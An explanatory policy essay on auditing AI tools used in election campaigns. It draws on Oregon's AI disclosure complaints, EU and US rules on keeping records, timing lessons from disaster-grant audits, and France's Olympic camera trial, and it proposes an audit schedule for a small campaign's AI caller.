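### A complaint four days before the primary

The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) requires campaign material to disclose realistic but false images, audio or video made with AI. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican running for Congress in 2026, posted several AI videos without a label. In one, his Democratic opponent and the governor torment frightened children beside a statue of a winged goat. The video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026).

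On Friday, May 15, Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, asked the state to investigate. The primary, which Lockwood lost, was the following Tuesday. Oregon votes by mail, so many people had probably voted before Doyle made her request. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported on August 12 that the investigation was continuing, and the state does not appear to have announced an outcome since. If the state takes Lockwood to court and wins, he could be fined up to $10,000.

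Lockwood denies breaking the law and told officials that nobody could mistake the videos for real events. His argument is reasonable, because the law covers only depictions a reasonable person would believe and exempts satire. But even if a court rejects it, the ruling cannot change what primary voters saw.

A fine would punish a person who may run again, but it would not correct the campaign, which no longer has staff to label a video, tell viewers about it or change how they approve the next one. Oregon's law lets the state seek an injunction while a campaign is still running, without proving that anyone was harmed, and the court must give the case priority. However, the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and there was only one full working day between Doyle's complaint and the primary.

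The same office took eleven months to close a simpler case that did not involve AI. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Hartford Closing Letter from Elections Division* (2026), dated April 13, 2026, gives May 7, 2025 as the date of the complaint, which concerned an event that a local candidate had organized. The Tillamook County Pioneer reports that the fine was $100. One case can't establish how long the office usually takes, but a campaign could open, go through its election and close within eleven months.

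A complaint against a committee that is still operating can have an effect within a day. In October 2026, a committee opposing Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for county chair in Portland, posted a photograph that resembled an interview she had given but made her look older and grimmer. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) reports that the file's metadata indicated it was "made with Google AI". A donor who helped the committee said the volunteer who designed its website had told her the picture was edited in Photoshop, not with AI. The committee took the picture off its website the day OPB told the donor about the complaint, but it was still on Instagram the next afternoon.

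Two weeks before an election, the reporter could still find someone to call and a file to examine, although the state had not ruled on the photograph and removing it was not an admission.

### Records that outlast the campaign

The table shows how long some European and American rules require organizations to keep records that could help an investigator.

| Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long |
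|---|---|---|
| EU deployer of a high-risk AI system | Logs under its control | At least six months |
| EU vendor of a high-risk AI system | Logs under its control | At least six months |
| EU vendor of a high-risk AI system | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU seller of political advertising services | Details such as the sponsor, the service and the payment | Seven years |
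| Treasurer of a US federal campaign committee | Financial records and copies of reports | Three years after filing the report they relate to |

The EU's AI Act provides for organizations that cease to exist only if they are vendors. Article 18 requires each member state to decide how technical documentation will remain available if a vendor goes bankrupt or stops operating. This documentation describes how the vendor designed and tested the system, so it would not include an old leaflet that a customer pasted into the system's instructions.

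The leaflet would be more likely to show up in the logs, but the Act has a gap in its rules on keeping them. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duty to keep logs, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the vendor's duty. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, and neither article assigns anyone to take over when a deployer dissolves. A campaign may assume that the vendor is keeping the logs, while the vendor considers the campaign responsible for exporting them before they are lost.

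These duties start in December 2027 and may not apply to many campaigns even then. EPD, a European network of democracy organizations, considers it very difficult to bring any AI application into the Act's high-risk category for elections (*Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems*, 2026).

The EU's political advertising rules, which have applied since October 10, 2025, are a better model for short-lived customers. They require the seller, who will probably outlast the campaign, to keep the records. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* gives the retention period as seven years. But an invoice can only show that a party paid for AI calls, and an investigator needs to know what the AI told people.

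Public archives can also disappear. According to *Google Removes Years of EU Political Ad Data Ahead of New Rules* (2025), a blog post relaying another outlet's report, Google withdrew public access to seven years of European political ads shortly before new rules took effect. Google may still have the data, but that doesn't help a researcher who relied on the archive.

In the United States, a federal committee's treasurer must keep its financial records even after the committee closes. Those records would show a payment to an AI vendor, but the rule doesn't require the treasurer to keep the AI system's logs. State and local committees, including the one in the council race, have their own rules.

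### Checks before and during use

An audit before use can keep a bad tool out of service, as Netflix's approvals can for its productions. It works best with narrow questions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other fields and recommends testing against a specific legal rule instead of asking whether a system is biased. An auditor of an AI caller could ask whether it identifies itself, gives the right poll closing time and stops when the treasurer presses the button. The auditor should also ask who reviews the calls and what would make that person intervene. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that the organizational chart companies often offer as evidence does not prove oversight.

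An early check can't catch later changes, such as the old leaflet added to the AI caller's instructions in the last week. Live monitoring could, but someone would have to do it when everyone is busiest.

An American organization that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year must commission an independent audit, due up to nine months after its financial year ends. After a flood in March, the audit may not be due for eighteen months, and a coalition that spends less than $1 million may have no audit at all. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has therefore also carried out "early warning" audits of disaster grants, which examine recipients' accounting and contracting while they are still spending the money.

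Auditors who work beside the people they are checking may go easy on them. The same inspector general's office withdrew thirteen reports by teams it had sent to observe the government's initial response to disasters. An internal review in 2019 found that managers had encouraged the teams to emphasize what went right. Raji and colleagues cite a similar result from nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. An auditor usually doesn't have time to get to know a campaign well, but could get to know a consultant who brings in new campaigns every year.

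Test calls avoid some of this problem because the auditor never has to meet the staff. They can also be unannounced. Raji and colleagues report research in which unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones could be better at finding organizational problems.

### Audits at closing time and afterwards

A closing audit depends on the overseer having something to withhold from the organization. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, does not let a committee terminate during an audit. The committee therefore still exists legally to answer questions, but it may have no staff or money. Film producers have a stronger reason to finish their paperwork, because SAG-AFTRA can withhold their deposit.

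Without such a reason, people may not do it. In one case before the Washington Public Disclosure Commission, a candidate for the Seattle school board had to file a financial report by December 11, 2023, after the general election. The candidate still hadn't filed it by the enforcement hearing, and the penalty was $250.

Federal campaign audits can be thorough but slow. The Federal Election Commission's audit of Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, published in 2012, found that the campaign had failed to file notices for nearly $2 million in large contributions. Candidates must file these notices within 48 hours of receiving large contributions in the last weeks before an election, so that voters can learn of the contributions before they vote. The campaign agreed to pay a $375,000 fine, which became public in January 2013, more than four years after the election. Obama had run again in 2012, so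 his committee still existed to pay the fine, but a losing council candidate's committee would probably have closed years earlier.

Congress ended the commission's random audits in 1979. The commission must audit publicly funded presidential campaigns, but otherwise it now mostly selects committees whose reports look deficient. Selecting this way saves effort, but it cannot show how common a mistake is among committees with tidy reports.

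An audit can finish within months if it checks a random sample instead of every case. In June 2006, ten months after Hurricane Katrina, the Government Accountability Office used 250 randomly chosen relief payments to individuals to estimate that about 16% of such payments after Katrina and Hurricane Rita, worth roughly $1 billion, were improper and potentially fraudulent. It reported early enough to influence how the government handled later disasters.

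Researchers could draw a similar sample of closed campaigns through AI vendors and consultants. Many campaigns leave no public material to examine, but a vendor may have logs from all its customers. If 5% of a vendor's 1,000 campaigns made a serious mistake, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Van Drunen describes how Europe's political advertising rules give researchers data through ad libraries and access requests, which could help them draw such a sample. Sampling after an election is too late to help its voters, but it can improve the product before the next one.

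### France's Olympic cameras

A French law of May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators to test AI video analysis at large events around the 2024 Olympics. The software looked for eight kinds of incident, including abandoned bags, dangerous crowding and people in forbidden areas, and the law prohibited facial recognition. It also required an evaluation from the start and set an end date of March 31, 2025.

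An independent committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, delivered its report in January 2025, about four months after the Paralympics. The committee found that results varied greatly with the task, the place and the position of the cameras. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but poor at finding abandoned objects. On the national railway, it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were judged relevant.

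Four months is fast for a public evaluation. It surely helped that the evaluation was planned in advance and that the police and the railway, as permanent bodies, could still answer questions after the Games. Because the results differed so much between tasks, auditors of other AI tools should report on each use separately.

Even so, the evaluation came after some officials had made up their minds. Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told members of parliament in September 2024 that the results were positive and that he favored continuing. Parliament later voted to extend the experiment, but the Constitutional Council struck down that provision in April 2025 because it did not belong in the bill. Anyone whose decision about a tool depends on an audit has to wait for the audit.

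### A sequence for the council campaign

None of the four designs is enough alone, but a small campaign could have a light version of each. The table uses the council candidate's AI caller as the example.

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| August, before the first call | A one-hour check of the script, the source of voting information and the stop button | Outside auditor, with the treasurer |
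| September to election day | Unannounced test calls, most of them in the last two weeks | Outside auditor, who phones the treasurer about any error at once |
| Within 30 days of the vote | The treasurer exports the logs and names a contact for complaints; the auditor confirms that the files open | Treasurer and auditor |
| The following spring | A detailed review of 60 randomly chosen campaigns | A different auditor, using the vendor's records |

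Neither the campaign nor the vendor should choose the auditor. Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their own inspectors favor lenient ones. They also describe a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they audited. The trial also assigned auditors at random and had others recheck some of their work, so the change in funding may not explain all of the improvement. A campaign scheme could copy all three features, with the local election office approving a list of auditors and drawing names from it.

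A fee in every customer's subscription could pay for the audits. Suppose the vendor serves 1,000 campaigns, each needs two and a half hours of an auditor's time, and each of the 60 detailed reviews takes another eight hours. At $60 an hour, the total is about $179,000, or $179 per campaign. That is far less than the $2,250 premium for the smaller bond in the earlier example, but unlike the bond, the fee compensates nobody. The vendor could also take a $500 deposit in August and return it after the closing check. This would not deter serious misconduct, but it should be enough to get a tired treasurer to come back and download some files.

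The party would hold the exported logs, as in the committee's shutdown plan. Since a party might want to get rid of an embarrassing recording, the vendor would keep a second copy that it could release only to the auditor or under a court order. For an independent candidate, the auditor could hold the first copy.

The party and vendor would keep recordings of voters for six months after the election, and scripts, records of changes and test results for two years. These periods seem about right given Oregon's deadlines. Voters there have at least 90 days after an election to complain, and officials generally have two years to act on their own, or five if somebody concealed the violation. If a complaint arrives, the party and vendor would keep the relevant recordings until it is settled.

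### Privacy, politics and emergencies

These logs would contain voters' voices and political opinions. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step* describes a Pennsylvania voter who told two canvassers that he thought AI was "terrible", not knowing that an AI app would process his comments for the campaign. Keeping the logs longer for accountability would expose people like him to leaks and misuse, and he never agreed to be part of an audit.

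Much of this risk comes from what voters say, whereas the auditor mostly needs what the caller says. The vendor could store the two separately, delete the voters' words first and give the auditor a random sample of calls. Some mistakes would then be harder to understand, because a wrong answer may depend on how the voter asked the question. That seems an acceptable loss for most campaigns. The phone numbers have to remain available for as long as the campaign might need to call people back with a correction.

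Political abuse is harder to prevent. All three people who filed the Oregon complaints were aligned with a candidate or party. Doyle was a candidate from the other party, and the woman who complained about the photograph had donated to Brim-Edwards. Bend Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website* reports that the third complaint, about a county candidate's pictures of herself, came from a consultant affiliated with a rival's campaign. Lockwood called the complaint against him an attempt to "weaponize" the law.

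An audit system that relies on complaints will mostly examine campaigns with attentive opponents. Selecting campaigns at random would spread the burden more fairly. Complaints should still supplement random selection, because opponents have good reason to look closely and a biased complainant can still be right.

The audit's scope matters too, because American courts have been sceptical of laws about AI in campaign speech. A federal judge restricted enforcement of Montana's disclosure law in September 2026 (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that courts had overturned laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire. An auditor who only checks the poll closing time, the caller's identity and the stop button does not have to judge whether satire is deceptive.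 A vendor could also require such an audit in its contract, which would raise fewer constitutional questions than a state mandate.

Opponents could use even a limited audit against a campaign if the news that it was "under audit" came out in October. Auditing every customer would make that news much less damaging. The auditor should also report privately to the treasurer before the vote, unless voters have received false information and the campaign refuses to correct it.

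Good records can also protect a campaign from a false accusation. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) reports that a news organization retracted its story calling a viral video of a county commissioner a deepfake. Someone with the original recording can answer such a claim much faster than someone who has to argue over visual details in the video.

In an emergency, even a one-hour check may be too slow. A relief team should be able to start using a tool immediately, as long as it saves its logs from the first message and someone outside the team reviews a sample within a day or two. The government took a similar approach after Katrina, when it paid people quickly and checked later.

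But late checks can also hurt people. In 2011, the government was still asking some Katrina survivors to return money that many had already spent, and Congress had to allow it to waive some of the debts. The first outside reviewer on duty should check warnings before grant applications, because an evacuation message that sends a family toward the water can't be reversed the way a wrong payment sometimes can.
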